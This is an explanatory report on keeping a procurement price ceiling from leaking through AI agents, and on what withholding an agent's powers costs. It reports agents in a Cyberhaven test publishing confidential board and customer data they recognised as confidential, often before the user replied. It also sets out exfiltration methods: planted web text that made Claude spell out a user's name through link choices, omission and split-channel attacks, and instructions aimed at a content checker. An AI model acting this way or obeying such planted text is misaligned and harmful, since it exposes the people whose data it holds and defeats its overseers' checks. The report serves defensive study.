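One sample policy for posting to a Teams channel checks the channel's members and requires the user's approval if any of them isn't allowed to read the message. But if the context is trusted, the policy allows the post without this check. It would stop an attacker from publishing the ceiling, but it wouldn't stop an agent from doing so by mistake in a trusted context.

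### What Microsoft has released

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (20 May 2026) announced that the company had added a version of FIDES to Agent Framework, its software for building agents. Microsoft calls the feature experimental, and developers have to turn it on. Once on, it hides untrusted tool results from the main model by default and can have a separate model without tools read them.

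The released version is simpler than the research design because its built-in confidentiality labels are levels (public, private and user identity) instead of sets of readers. A private bid therefore could not go into an email limited to public data, even if the recipient was the company that wrote the bid. Microsoft also lists label creep as a limitation, meaning that one untrusted item in the context makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer removes the item.

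Forgotten labels are another risk. Microsoft's framework treats unlabelled tool results as untrusted and public, and its documentation describes this as secure by default. That is true only for integrity. If developers forgot to label the ceiling, the framework would treat it as public. A rule limiting emails to public data would then let it through, and only the integrity check could stop it. Developers can change the default to private, which would be wiser for an agent that reads Restricted records.

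Microsoft has also worked with GitHub, its code-hosting company, on experimental label checks for selected GitHub tools in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent. GitHub's server labels material from public code repositories as public and untrusted, and material from private repositories as private and trusted. That may be reasonable for a company's own code, but a sealed bid is both private and untrusted, so a procurement system that copied this rule would wrongly label Bid D as trusted.

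## What can leak through the agent's own words and choices?

An outgoing message can reveal the price ceiling without mentioning it. Suppose the officer's agent emails two of the five bidders the same short invitation to negotiate. The email contains nothing secret, but the agent chose the recipients by comparing their prices with the ceiling. A company that learns who received it can narrow down the ceiling. This is an implicit flow, in which information leaks through an agent's actions rather than the content it sends.

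Many of an agent's small decisions can carry information this way, including how it phrases an answer, what it leaves out, which links it opens, how it orders its tasks and what search queries it writes. A hostile document can make any of these choices depend on the ceiling, and they can also depend on it when no attacker is involved.

### Explicit secrecy and non-interference

Explicit secrecy covers only content. A run satisfies it if, with the agent's actions held fixed, a different secret would have left the content of every outgoing message unchanged. The two invitations meet this standard because their wording would be the same whatever the ceiling was. Software that tracks only the data inside a tool call can guarantee explicit secrecy at most.

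Under non-interference, the stricter standard mentioned earlier, the secret may not affect anything an outsider can observe, including which actions the agent takes. If *p* stands for all the public inputs, *s* and *s*′ for any two possible secrets, and *O* for what the outsider observes, the rule is

$$O(p,s)=O(p,s')$$

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the rule for an agent is that each possible observation must be equally likely under both secrets.

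The invitations fail this test. If the ceiling were $420,000 instead of $480,000, Bid D would be too expensive at $430,000, and its bidder would not receive an invitation.

Strict non-interference would defeat the purpose of having a price ceiling. The agency sets the ceiling to affect which companies reach the negotiations and which one wins, and bidders can see both. Even the timing of a message could violate non-interference. If the agent takes longer to answer a bidder's question because more bids fall under the ceiling, the delay depends on the secret.

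Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *GIF* that any token in a model's context may slightly affect any later token. A check that tolerates no influence at all would have to restrict almost everything the model writes, or require a calculation too large to finish. They propose measuring how much information flows and acting only when the amount is large.

### How much a choice can reveal

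Information theory measures information in bits. Identifying one of *N* equally likely possibilities takes log₂ *N* bits, and a yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit.

Suppose the company behind Bid D knows only that the ceiling is a multiple of $1,000 from $0 to $1,023,000. That leaves 1,024 possible values, or 10 bits of uncertainty. An agent at the agency answers price enquiries, revealing only whether a proposed price exceeds the ceiling. The company can find the exact figure by always asking about the middle of the remaining range.

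| Price proposed | Exceeds the ceiling? | Ceilings still possible |
|---|---|---|
| $512,000 | Yes | $0 to $511,000 (512 values) |
| $256,000 | No | $256,000 to $511,000 (256) |
| $384,000 | No | $384,000 to $511,000 (128) |
| $448,000 | No | $448,000 to $511,000 (64) |
| $480,000 | No | $480,000 to $511,000 (32) |
| $496,000 | Yes | $480,000 to $495,000 (16) |
| $488,000 | Yes | $480,000 to $487,000 (8) |
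| $484,000 | Yes | $480,000 to $483,000 (4) |
| $482,000 | Yes | $480,000 or $481,000 (2) |
| $481,000 | Yes | $480,000 (1) |

No single reply contains the ceiling, and a scanner searching the replies for "480,000" would find it only where the agent repeated the company's question.

This works because the company chooses each price after seeing the previous reply. If ten cooperating companies submitted ten prices at once, the replies would reveal only which of 11 possible positions the ceiling occupied among those prices, or at most about 3.5 bits. A single sealed round therefore reveals much less than a conversation with the same number of replies.

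Other choices can carry more than one bit at a time.

| What the outsider sees | Possible outcomes | Most it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent replies | 2 | 1 bit |
| Which of 26 links the agent opens | 26 | 4.7 bits |
| The order in which it opens five pages | 120 | 6.9 bits |
| Which of ten pages it opens, in any combination | 1,024 | 10 bits |

The right instructions in Bid D could get the agent to reveal the ceiling in one visit to the bidder's website by opening a particular combination of ten pages.

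These figures are upper limits that assume the agent follows the attacker's code perfectly. Mistakes slow the leak but don't necessarily stop it. If one yes-or-no signal in ten comes out wrong at random, each signal can still carry about 0.53 bits, so the attacker would need roughly 19 signals instead of 10.

A few bits can also be valuable. The company needs only one bit to learn that its $430,000 offer is below the ceiling.

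### Spelling out a name with links

In July 2026 Ayush Paul showed that Claude, Anthropic's assistant, could leak personal details through its choice of links. Claude can remember facts from a user's earlier conversations and can fetch web pages with a tool. Willison (2026) explains that, to guard against leaks, Anthropic had let the tool open an address only if the user had typed exactly that address or Claude's search tool had returned it. This blocked the usual attack, in which a model adds private data to the end of an address, however persuasive the planted text was.

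But the tool could also open links on pages it had already fetched. In *The Read-Only Lie*, dyb describes a website that Paul built for an invented coffee shop. The site carried a false notice that AI assistants had to identify their user before continuing, by following links one letter at a time. There was a link for each letter, and each choice led to further links. Claude opened a series of these existing links without having to compose an address, and its requests to Paul's server spelled out the answer.

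Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer this way. The site showed the notice only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, which made the attack harder to spot. Each choice among 26 letters can carry up to 4.7 bits, but letters in names carry less because names are predictable. The agent would need three such choices to send the ceiling, or six if it chose among links for the ten digits.

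The fetching tool could request pages but could not submit forms or change anything. dyb argues that calling such a tool read-only is misleading, because each request sends information out in its address. The same applies to any agent that browses the web.

Anthropic confirmed the flaw but paid no reward, saying its own staff had already found it. It then stopped the tool from following links on the pages it fetched, which closed this route. The tool can still choose which search results to open. If an attacker could get 26 suitable pages into the results, planted text could in principle make the tool spell out data in the same way, by opening one page for each letter.

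The version of the fetching tool that developers add to their own products originally accepted any address in a user message, according to a September 2025 entry in Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*. Many applications paste outside text into those messages. If the procurement software did this with Bid D, the tool would accept every link in the bid as though the officer had typed it. Anthropic's documentation warned of a remaining risk and recommended the tool only for trusted settings or data that was not sensitive. Developers could also restrict the tool to a list of domains, although attackers have used relays to get around such lists in other products.

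### Search queries that expose private documents

An agent's search queries can carry information out of the organisation even if the agent never opens an attacker's page. *Reasoning over Public and Private Data in Retrieval-Based Systems* (Arora, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem in systems that answer a question through several rounds of search. After each round, the software combines the question with the text it has found to form the next query. If the first round retrieves a private document and the second searches a public source, the public source's operator receives the private text.

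Two questions an employee might ask illustrate the problem. The first is which of a competitor's newly released products resemble the company's unannounced ones. The system can look up the competitor's products on the web and then search the company's files, so no private information leaves the company. The second is whether any company has ever released something like the product now in development. To answer that, the system would read the confidential design first and then use details from it to search the web, which could leak them.

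Arora and colleagues apply the Bell-LaPadula rules to this case. The system may use public results in a private search but not the reverse, so it has to finish its public searches first. They also consider a stricter rule, under which questions that the private files can answer alone should never reach a public source. Even the wording of a question can be sensitive. An officer who typed "scanning services under $480,000" would expose the ceiling in the first search.

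The restrictions made the answers worse. Protecting the documents reduced performance by more than 19% compared with a system that searched in any order, and protecting the questions as well reduced it by 57%. Searching in several rounds had improved answers. On a standard set of questions about Wikipedia, a second round raised the share of exact answers by 26.4 percentage points, a relative gain of 75%.

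These figures describe 2022 systems, which put retrieved text directly into the next query. A current agent writes its own queries and can leave the secret out, but it may still use what it has read. After seeing the ceiling, it might search for "scanner lease for 480,000 pages or dollars" or, less obviously, look up the finances of the one company whose bid is far below the ceiling.

The procurement agency could follow the same order for part of the task. The agent does not need the ceiling to find the market price of a scanner, so it can do that search first. But it cannot anticipate every question. If the comparison makes one bid look suspicious, the agent may need to search the web after it has read the ceiling, and the search topic would then depend on the secret.

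### Shared work, omissions and separate channels

An outsider can also obtain a secret through ordinary requests that contain no hidden commands. Shim and colleagues demonstrated this in September 2026 with agents that hold one person's private records and deal with other people. In their main example, Jane's agent knows Mark's mental health diagnosis, and Mark's former wife, Emily, wants to learn it. The researchers tested three new attacks.

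- **Shared work:** Emily creates a shared page about the case and asks the agent to fill in its section. The agent treats this as collaboration and writes down the diagnosis.
- **Omission:** Emily lists true and false statements about Mark and asks the agent to delete the wrong ones. The statements it leaves in place are the true ones, although it has written nothing.
- **Separate channels:** Emily emails the agent a request to reply only that the work is complete. A shared page elsewhere asks for the details. The email conversation looks harmless, and the agent discloses the diagnosis on the page.

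A bidder could use the omission attack by sending the agency a form that lists 20 possible budget limits and asks its agent to strike out those that do not apply. If the agent struck out every figure except $480,000, it would reveal the limit. The bidder would have to guess well enough to include the right figure in the list.

Shim and colleagues first tried the attacks on an agent with detailed instructions to verify who was asking and get the owner's consent. These instructions worked well against impersonation and false urgency, but applied only when the agent recognised a request for information. The researchers then added their own defence, FLOWSEAL. The table shows the share of sensitive items that leaked.

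| Attack | Consent instructions only | FLOWSEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and other earlier methods | 1.9% to 3.0% | 0% to 0.3% |
| Shared work | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Omission | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Separate channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

FLOWSEAL puts an interceptor, an ordinary program outside the model, between the agent and its tools. The software first registers each sensitive record with its owner and the people who may receive it. When the agent reads a record, the interceptor logs the read. When the agent tries to write or share something, the interceptor looks up the recipient, then allows the action if the recipient is trusted and blocks it if the recipient is known to be hostile.

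Most outsiders are neither, so the interceptor sends the message to a second language model, the content checker. The checker receives only the protected records and the proposed text, and it outputs one word, safe or blocked. Because it does not receive the conversation, Emily's story about collaboration cannot influence it directly. The agent can rewrite a blocked message or ask the owner to approve the release.

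FLOWSEAL completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences and 44.7% for the consent instructions in the table. In a small live test on Gmail and the note-taking service Notion, the rate of leaks through omission was zero with FLOWSEAL and 34.7% with another defence.

Shim and colleagues prove that protected information cannot reach an unauthorised recipient through a write unless the checker wrongly classifies it as safe. The proof assumes that the software has registered every sensitive record. In one failed test, the agent released a health detail that the software had not registered.

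The tests excluded prompt injection. Shim and colleagues write that an injection could take over the agent's plan and bypass their defence, and they point to recent progress in training models to resist such attacks. Indirect injections still succeed against strong models often enough for this exclusion to matter. The interceptor would inspect an email that the agent wrote because of Bid D, but the published algorithm runs every reading tool without checking its destination. If a developer classed web fetching as reading, the attack on Claude would get past the interceptor. An agency would have to treat searches and page requests as outgoing messages.

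Planted text might also reach the checker inside the message it is judging. Shim and colleagues do not show the checker the conversation, but Bid D could make the agent write an email that also contains instructions for the checker.

### Tracing influence through the model

FLOWSEAL assumes that a message might depend on every protected record the agent has read. Researchers have also tried to work out which text influenced an output, so that a defence can ignore the rest.

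*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, software that examines an agent's records after the agent has finished. It reconstructs where each piece of outside text went, including through the agent's memory into later sessions. For each sensitive action, it first looks for content with the same meaning as the source, even if reworded. If it finds none, it removes or replaces the source and estimates whether the agent would still have taken the action.

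The last step can detect implicit flows. In one example, a poisoned search result made an agent send its research to an attacker's server instead of running the next program. The message contained none of the search result's text, but replacing the result with neutral text changed which tool the agent used. An agency could apply the same test to the ceiling by substituting another figure and checking whether the agent still opened the same links. It would need several runs with each figure, because a model's choices vary between runs anyway.

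Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios from 20 agent systems. NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the flows, and 92.1% of its alarms were correct. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 0.928, against 0.522 for FIDES. The comparison favours NeuroTaint because the team designed the benchmark around the kinds of flow it tracks. The two systems also have different purposes, since FIDES blocks actions in advance and NeuroTaint reports a leak after it happens.

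GIF, the method by Štorek and colleagues, instead uses the model's embeddings, the vectors that represent each token. It measures the influence of a passage, such as the line containing the ceiling, by how much the probabilities of the next token would change if the passage's embeddings shifted slightly at random. A larger change means a stronger influence.

The formal quantity is the mutual information *I*(*U*;*Y*), which measures how much the next token *Y* reveals about the random shift *U*. Calculating it exactly would take too long, so Štorek and colleagues calculate a substitute:

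$$G(\tau)=\tfrac12\log\det(E+\tau M)$$

Here τ sets the size of the shift, *E* is the identity matrix, and the matrix *M* describes how strongly a shift in each direction changes the next-token probabilities. They prove that

$$I(U;Y)\le G(\tau)+o(\tau)\qquad\text{as }\tau\to 0$$

The term *o*(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ, so for small enough shifts, the substitute underestimates the influence by at most a negligible amount.

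The proof covers the effect of one passage in one fixed prompt on one next token. It assumes that the model's internal state changes smoothly enough near that prompt that a straight-line approximation has an error no larger than a constant times the square of the shift. Lean 4, a proof-checking program, has confirmed the mathematics under these conditions. The proof does not cover a whole email, a series of tool calls or a deployed model, and it does not bound the effect of replacing one secret with another.

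This last gap could hide a leak of the ceiling. Suppose Bidder D asks whether $430,000 is within the limit, and the model is almost certain that it should answer "yes". A tiny shift in the representation of the $480,000 ceiling would barely change that answer, so GIF could give the ceiling a score near zero. But if the ceiling were $420,000, the answer would be "no", so the reply can carry a full bit of information about it. NeuroTaint's method of replacing the source would be better suited to finding this flow, although it offers no comparable proof.

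GIF's scores are also in bits, but they are not comparable with the counts for links and replies because they measure sensitivity to small shifts. In one example, a job applicant's planted text controls a hiring recommendation. That text scores 82 bits and the genuine hiring criteria score 27, but this does not mean that someone could recover 82 bits of a secret from the recommendation.

In tests on six open models, GIF was much better at tracing injected instructions than private information. Štorek and colleagues ranked tokens by their influence on each action and counted how many of the top 50 belonged to the known injection or secret. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this count separated successful attacks from other runs with average scores of 0.91 and 0.92 on two injection benchmarks and 0.75 on a privacy-leak benchmark. The test already had the relevant passages labeled,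 but a real agency would have to supply those labels.

GIF can also reduce the work of a second model that judges an agent's actions by giving it only the highest-scoring passages of the record. This judge was about as accurate as one that read everything, and sometimes better, while using up to 73% fewer tokens on the injection benchmarks. A different model from the one that runs the agent can compute the scores. On one benchmark, a model with 0.6 billion parameters could replace one 200 times larger with almost no loss of accuracy, so the method may work with commercial models whose internals aren't accessible. But a strong influence is not necessarily a leak, and the judge still has to decide whether to allow the action.

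### Deciding what may leave

The agency has to tell companies whether it will negotiate with them, so somebody must decide how much each message may reveal. Tracking the data more accurately does not settle this question of declassification.

AI agents disclosed confidential information in a test by the data security company Cyberhaven that left them to decide what to publish. According to Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026), the company asked agents built on five models to prepare and publish a report on six months of product performance. The agents could read relevant internal documents, including confidential board papers and customer data. The article mentions no attacker or planted instructions.

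The agents made confidential information public in 87 of 100 runs. Three open-weight models did so in 57 of 60 runs, and in 16 of those they published entire confidential files. The other two models did so in 30 of 40 runs. Agents often recognised during the task that the information was confidential and disclosed it anyway. In some leaks, the agent put details from a document into new text, which a rule against sending particular files would not catch.

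Asking the user for permission did not help much. Cyberhaven had programmed its simulated user to tell the agents to use their own judgement, so the user was never a firm check. But in 69 of the 87 disclosures, the agent published the material without raising it with the user at all. In 54, it published before the user had responded.

The test covered one invented company and one task, so 87% is not a general rate for business agents. Software classified the results. People who reviewed 29 runs confirmed a public disclosure in every one and agreed with the software's classification in 26. Cyberhaven sells data security software, so it has an interest in alarming results, though it left its own product for agents out of the test. Comparable evidence is scarce, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* notes that leaks during routine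 work have received less study than deliberate attacks.

FLOWSEAL's low leak rates show that a separate judge can do better than the agent, but the defence depends heavily on that judge. When Shim and colleagues replaced the checker's answer with an automatic "safe" for unknown recipients, 24.9% of sensitive items leaked in the shared-work attack. When they replaced it with an automatic "blocked", the leak rate was 1.3%, but the agent completed none of its harmless tasks. The outside program ensures that each message is checked, and the language model makes the difficult decision.

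FLOWSEAL also prevented many proper releases. In another test, the recipient had a legitimate reason to receive the records and the owner was willing to consent. The agent with FLOWSEAL disclosed them in 32.7% of cases, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% under four other defences. It asked for consent less often, which Shim and colleagues attribute to greater caution. A procurement office using such an agent could fail to send a bidder information that the bidder was entitled to.

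Judging messages one at a time can also miss a leak spread across several of them. Shim and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that an attacker could split one fact across several writes that each look harmless to the checker. For ordinary programs, a tool called Anosy tracks what an observer has learned across several releases of information. A judge for the procurement agent would need a similar history for every bidder, including what companies might learn by sharing their replies. Without it, the officer could read and approve each of the ten answers about prices and still give the company the exact ceiling.

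## Which powers can be withheld from the agent, and at what cost?

An agency can prevent data theft by withholding any one of the three powers it requires: reading private data, reading outside text and sending something out. This works even if the model fails to recognise the attack. Defences that depend on recognising attacks have a poor record against determined attackers. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. They got past most of them more than 90% of the time, though the developers of most had originally measured attack success rates near zero (Willison, *New prompt injection papers*, 2025).

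The cost of withholding a power is the work that the agent can no longer do.

### Removing one condition at a time

Without outside documents, the agent would have the ceiling but no bids to compare with it. The officer could type the five prices into a form that accepts only numbers, so that no sentence from Bid D reached the model. But the officer would then do most of the work, and the agent could not read the annexes or judge the quality of the offers.

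Without access to Restricted records, the agent could still rank the bids, and the officer would check them against the ceiling. This takes a minute with five totals, but could take hours in a tender with 400 separately priced items, each with its own limit. The agent couldn't leak the ceiling, but the other companies' prices would still be exposed if it could send email.

The agent could do the whole comparison without an outbound channel. It would have no web search or email, and the officer would see its answer as plain text, without working links or pictures. The officer would have to look up the scanner's market price and send the clarification email. This option preserves the most of what the officer asked for, but the agency has to find and close every channel, and the officer has to check anything the agent writes before passing it to a bidder. Bid D could also still distort the ranking.

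### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that developers give an agent at most two of three properties until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. The properties are processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to "change state or communicate externally". Changing state includes actions such as deleting a file or making a payment, so the rule covers more than data theft. The limit applies to each session separately, and a new session starts with an empty context.

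Meta applies the rule to an assistant that manages an inbox. The developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, keep private data away from it, or let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The first option would not suit the procurement agent, because it has to read bids from outsiders.

The rule has two exceptions. An agent that needs all three properties in one session may have them if a person approves its actions or the developer has "another reliable means of validation". An agent may also swap one property for another during a session. In Meta's example, it browses the internet first, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems, and cannot switch back.

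The procurement agent could search for scanner prices, lose its web and email tools, and then retrieve the ceiling. But the bids are also private data, so the agent would have to finish searching before it opened them, and the officer would have to tell it which scanner to look up. Software outside the model must enforce the removal of the tools. That software must also keep the agent's notes out of later sessions that have email, or the ceiling could leak then.

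Willison called the rule the best practical advice available while no reliable defence exists, and welcomed its inclusion of state changes. He later objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrustworthy inputs and state changes as "safe". An agent with no private data can still do damage. For example, instructions in Bid D might make it send the other bidders a false deadline. Willison added that an exception for this combination would spoil the rule's simplicity. Meta does warn that the rule is no substitute for least privilege and does not prevent every harm.

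The exception for human approval is probably the bigger weakness, because many useful agents need all three properties. Meta acknowledges that a design can follow the rule and still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

David C recommends a stricter principle, which came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The separate correspondence agents described earlier meet this standard, since each sees only one company's bid and the public notice. But an agent that followed it could not evaluate the bids, because that requires comparing them and neither company may see the other's.

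### Separate agents and one-way transfer

The agency can get closer to completing the full task by adding an agent to those that handle correspondence. This agent works at the Restricted level, compares all the bids with the ceiling and has no outbound channel. Files can move up to it from the correspondence agents, but nothing moves down automatically. The officer reads the comparison and tells the correspondence agents what to write.

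This keeps the ceiling away from every agent that writes to outsiders. But the correspondence agents cannot use the result of the comparison, so the officer has to supply the reasons in any letter that explains a rejection. The agency has to trust its labels, the software that blocks downward transfers, and the officer's judgement about what to release. One-way transfer also does not remove hostile text, so Bid D reaches the comparison agent with its instructions intact and can still influence the recommendation.

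Governments use the same principle to connect networks at different classification levels. In 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued guidance on cross domain architecture, the systems that control such connections. According to Osborne Clarke's legal bulletin *Regulatory Outlook*, these systems prevent unauthorised flows, such as from a classified network to an unclassified one, but allow authorised transfers. Governments publish little about how they separate AI agents on classified networks. A cross domain system could control the files that agents exchange, but a model's free text would be harder to check than a form with fixed fields.

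### Fixed destinations and narrow permissions

A fixed list of approved destinations stopped every leak in Rahman and Kim's tests, but attackers have used approved domains as relays in real products. Such a list is difficult for the agency to use because Bidder D belongs on it for part of the tender.

The list could change with the stage of the work. During the evaluation, the agent could write only to the officer. Once the agency had decided whom to invite, the officer could add the bidders to the list and start a new session without the ceiling. This would prevent the agent from sending the ceiling to a bidder during the evaluation, but also from asking one about a delivery date or opening a useful unlisted website. The agency would have to trust everyone on the list and whoever maintains it, and rely on the listed servers not forwarding data.

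Narrow permissions limit what the agent can reach. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, gives a hypothetical example from procurement. An organisation grants an agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at installation. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it changes contracts and approves payments. The records look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out the actions.

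The officer's agent could instead be allowed only to read the seven records in this tender and write one report, until the evaluation ends. Instructions in Bid D could then not make it fetch prices from other tenders. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) supports this approach, noting that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without showing which actions anyone has authorised.

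Narrow permissions do not protect the ceiling itself, because the agent needs it for the task. They also stop the agent from following an unexpected lead, such as an earlier contract with the same company, until somebody grants access, so maintaining them takes continuing work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing, a similar practice, safe but "high-maintenance", since someone has to configure each new capability. The agency must trust whoever sets the permissions and the software that enforces them.

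### Restricted modes in current products

Some products now let users or administrators withhold several powers at once. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* announced one such setting, Lockdown Mode, in February 2026. The setting became available to personal accounts in June, as Chowdhry (2026) reports in *OpenAI Introduces Lockdown Mode To Reduce Prompt Injection Data Exfiltration Risks*.

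The setting mainly closes outbound channels. According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, it limits web browsing to stored copies of pages and turns off agent mode and deep research, a feature for longer investigations. ChatGPT also may not display images in ordinary answers. Users can still upload files, so the officer could upload the bids and the ceiling for comparison. Search results may be out of date, which could matter for the scanner's price.

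Even with Lockdown Mode on, hostile instructions in an uploaded bid can make ChatGPT's answer wrong, and OpenAI does not guarantee that no data will leak. Connected apps are one way data could still leak, because the mode does not automatically disable all of them in workspaces managed by an organisation. Administrators have to choose which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises against letting even a trusted app write anything unless the administrator can confirm that an attacker cannot see the effect. People with personal accounts can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat. The mode also does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agency therefore has to trust OpenAI's controls and its own administrators' choices.

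The settings that PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) recommends include no single equivalent switch. PromptArmor, which sells risk monitoring, sets out three profiles. The middle one limits Cowork to chosen users and blocks plugins that can change data in outside services. This removes some routes for a leak, but it also stops Cowork from updating a supplier's system, and the agency still has to trust the remaining tools. The most cautious profile makes Cowork unavailable to everyone. PromptArmor advises limiting finance and legal teams to pilot use until further controls are in place.

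### What a reviewer needs to see

Many of these arrangements release information only if a person approves. An approval request usually describes the next action, which may look harmless on its own. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Instructions in a supplier's note make the agent copy the individual invoice lines into the report. The agent then asks for approval to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and file name are both acceptable, so the approver could detect the problem only from the file's history.

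Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of presenting such requests. They divided 80 volunteers into groups of 20, and each person judged 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
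| Exact details, the user's original rule and a log of all steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The summary stated what the action would do in light of the earlier steps, such as sending the auditor a file built from individual invoice lines, and reviewers could open the evidence behind it. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The further gain from the summary is uncertain because the estimated range for the difference included zero. When a violation depended on how several steps were connected, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests whether they saw the log or the summary.

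The summaries in this study were correct, but a working product has to produce them itself. In a separate test, the researchers' monitoring software detected 89.2% of 120 violations. Reviewers would have received no useful warning about the rest.

Before approving an email to Bidder D, the officer would need to see the real recipient, the whole text, any attachments and the full address behind every link or picture. The software must not load the pictures while displaying the draft. It should show that the agent has read the ceiling, repeat the rule against disclosing it, and list what the agency has already told that bidder. If anything changes after approval, the software should ask for approval again.

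### How often people notice

People often miss harmful actions by an agent. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people carried out realistic tasks, including choosing a job candidate and managing email, with agents that the researchers had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed an attack and 2.7% identified it correctly, although 75.3% had felt confident they could recognise AI risks. Technical experts did worse in some scenarios, partly because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its content.

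Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a similar problem with approval requests in that coding agent. For the study, a research company replaced one ordinary request in a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Of 1,053 paid testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is good evidence of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention because they have to approve so much.

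In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they review a few large decisions more carefully than many small ones, though they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

People did better in Yan's (2026) study of everyday tasks, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those.

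Another group first wrote standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This group blocked only 39.6% of the unrequested actions, mostly because people approved them when asked. Yan did not randomly assign all of this group's participants, so the comparison is less reliable. The result still suggests that the agency should set "never" for sending Restricted records to bidders.

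The studies measured different things, but reviewers did best when harmful requests were common. Half of the requests were harmful in Hossain and colleagues' study and more than a third in Yan's, while Anthropic's testers saw one in a session. A procurement officer might approve hundreds of harmless emails before seeing a harmful one, so the reviewers' lower success rates are probably the better guide.

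An automatic check did much better than people on the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, blocking 937 of 1,053 (89.0%). People rejected only six that the check allowed, so using both would have stopped 89.6%. Anthropic sells the product and used these results to justify replacing manual approval as the default. The test used obviously dangerous commands, not subtle leaks such as a polite email that hints at a price. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems.

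Reviewers would probably do better if the agency asked them less often. It could let the agent read and calculate freely within a closed session and require approval only for messages that leave the agency. PromptArmor recommends barring users from selecting "Don't ask again" for Cowork's emails and file changes. A person then has to review each one, which adds to reviewers' fatigue if Cowork makes many small changes.

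### Official guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, including the US National Security Agency and the NCSC, recommend using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". On a plain reading, this rules out an agent that handles records up to the Restricted ceiling. For agents that organisations do deploy, the agencies recommend minimal privileges, separate agents for different functions, and human approval for actions where a mistake would be serious, such as sending data out of a network. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval.

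The NCSC published interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the advice urged organisations to use sandboxing, human oversight and tightly controlled access. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* adds that agents need an emergency shutdown safeguard. Stopping an agent would limit further damage but could not recover a price a bidder had already received. The NCSC is still preparing formal guidance to replace this advice. Greenberg quotes other NCSC guidance that an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions.

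NIST, the US federal standards institute, is adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI. Its proposed use cases include single agents and groups of agents.

David C also recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker usually has to refine an attack and the early attempts may appear in the logs. Logging would not help against a company that had practised on its own copy of the product. David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool if an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

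An agency that accepts the risk could arrange its work as follows.

| Use | What to withhold | Arrangement | Work left to people | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal question answering | Outside documents and outbound channels | The agent searches only staff documents that the user may read, and answers in plain text | Web research and questions about outside documents | Mislabelled records, to staff who should not see them |
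| Email handling | Restricted records and other people's correspondence | A separate agent for each correspondent replies only to that address, with approval for attachments | Replies that need confidential figures | Internal notes that someone has left in the correspondence |
| Work with outside bidders | Outbound channels while the agent compares bids | One closed agent makes the comparison, and separate agents write to each bidder | Later web research and decisions about what to tell bidders | Whatever the officer's letters and choice of recipients reveal |
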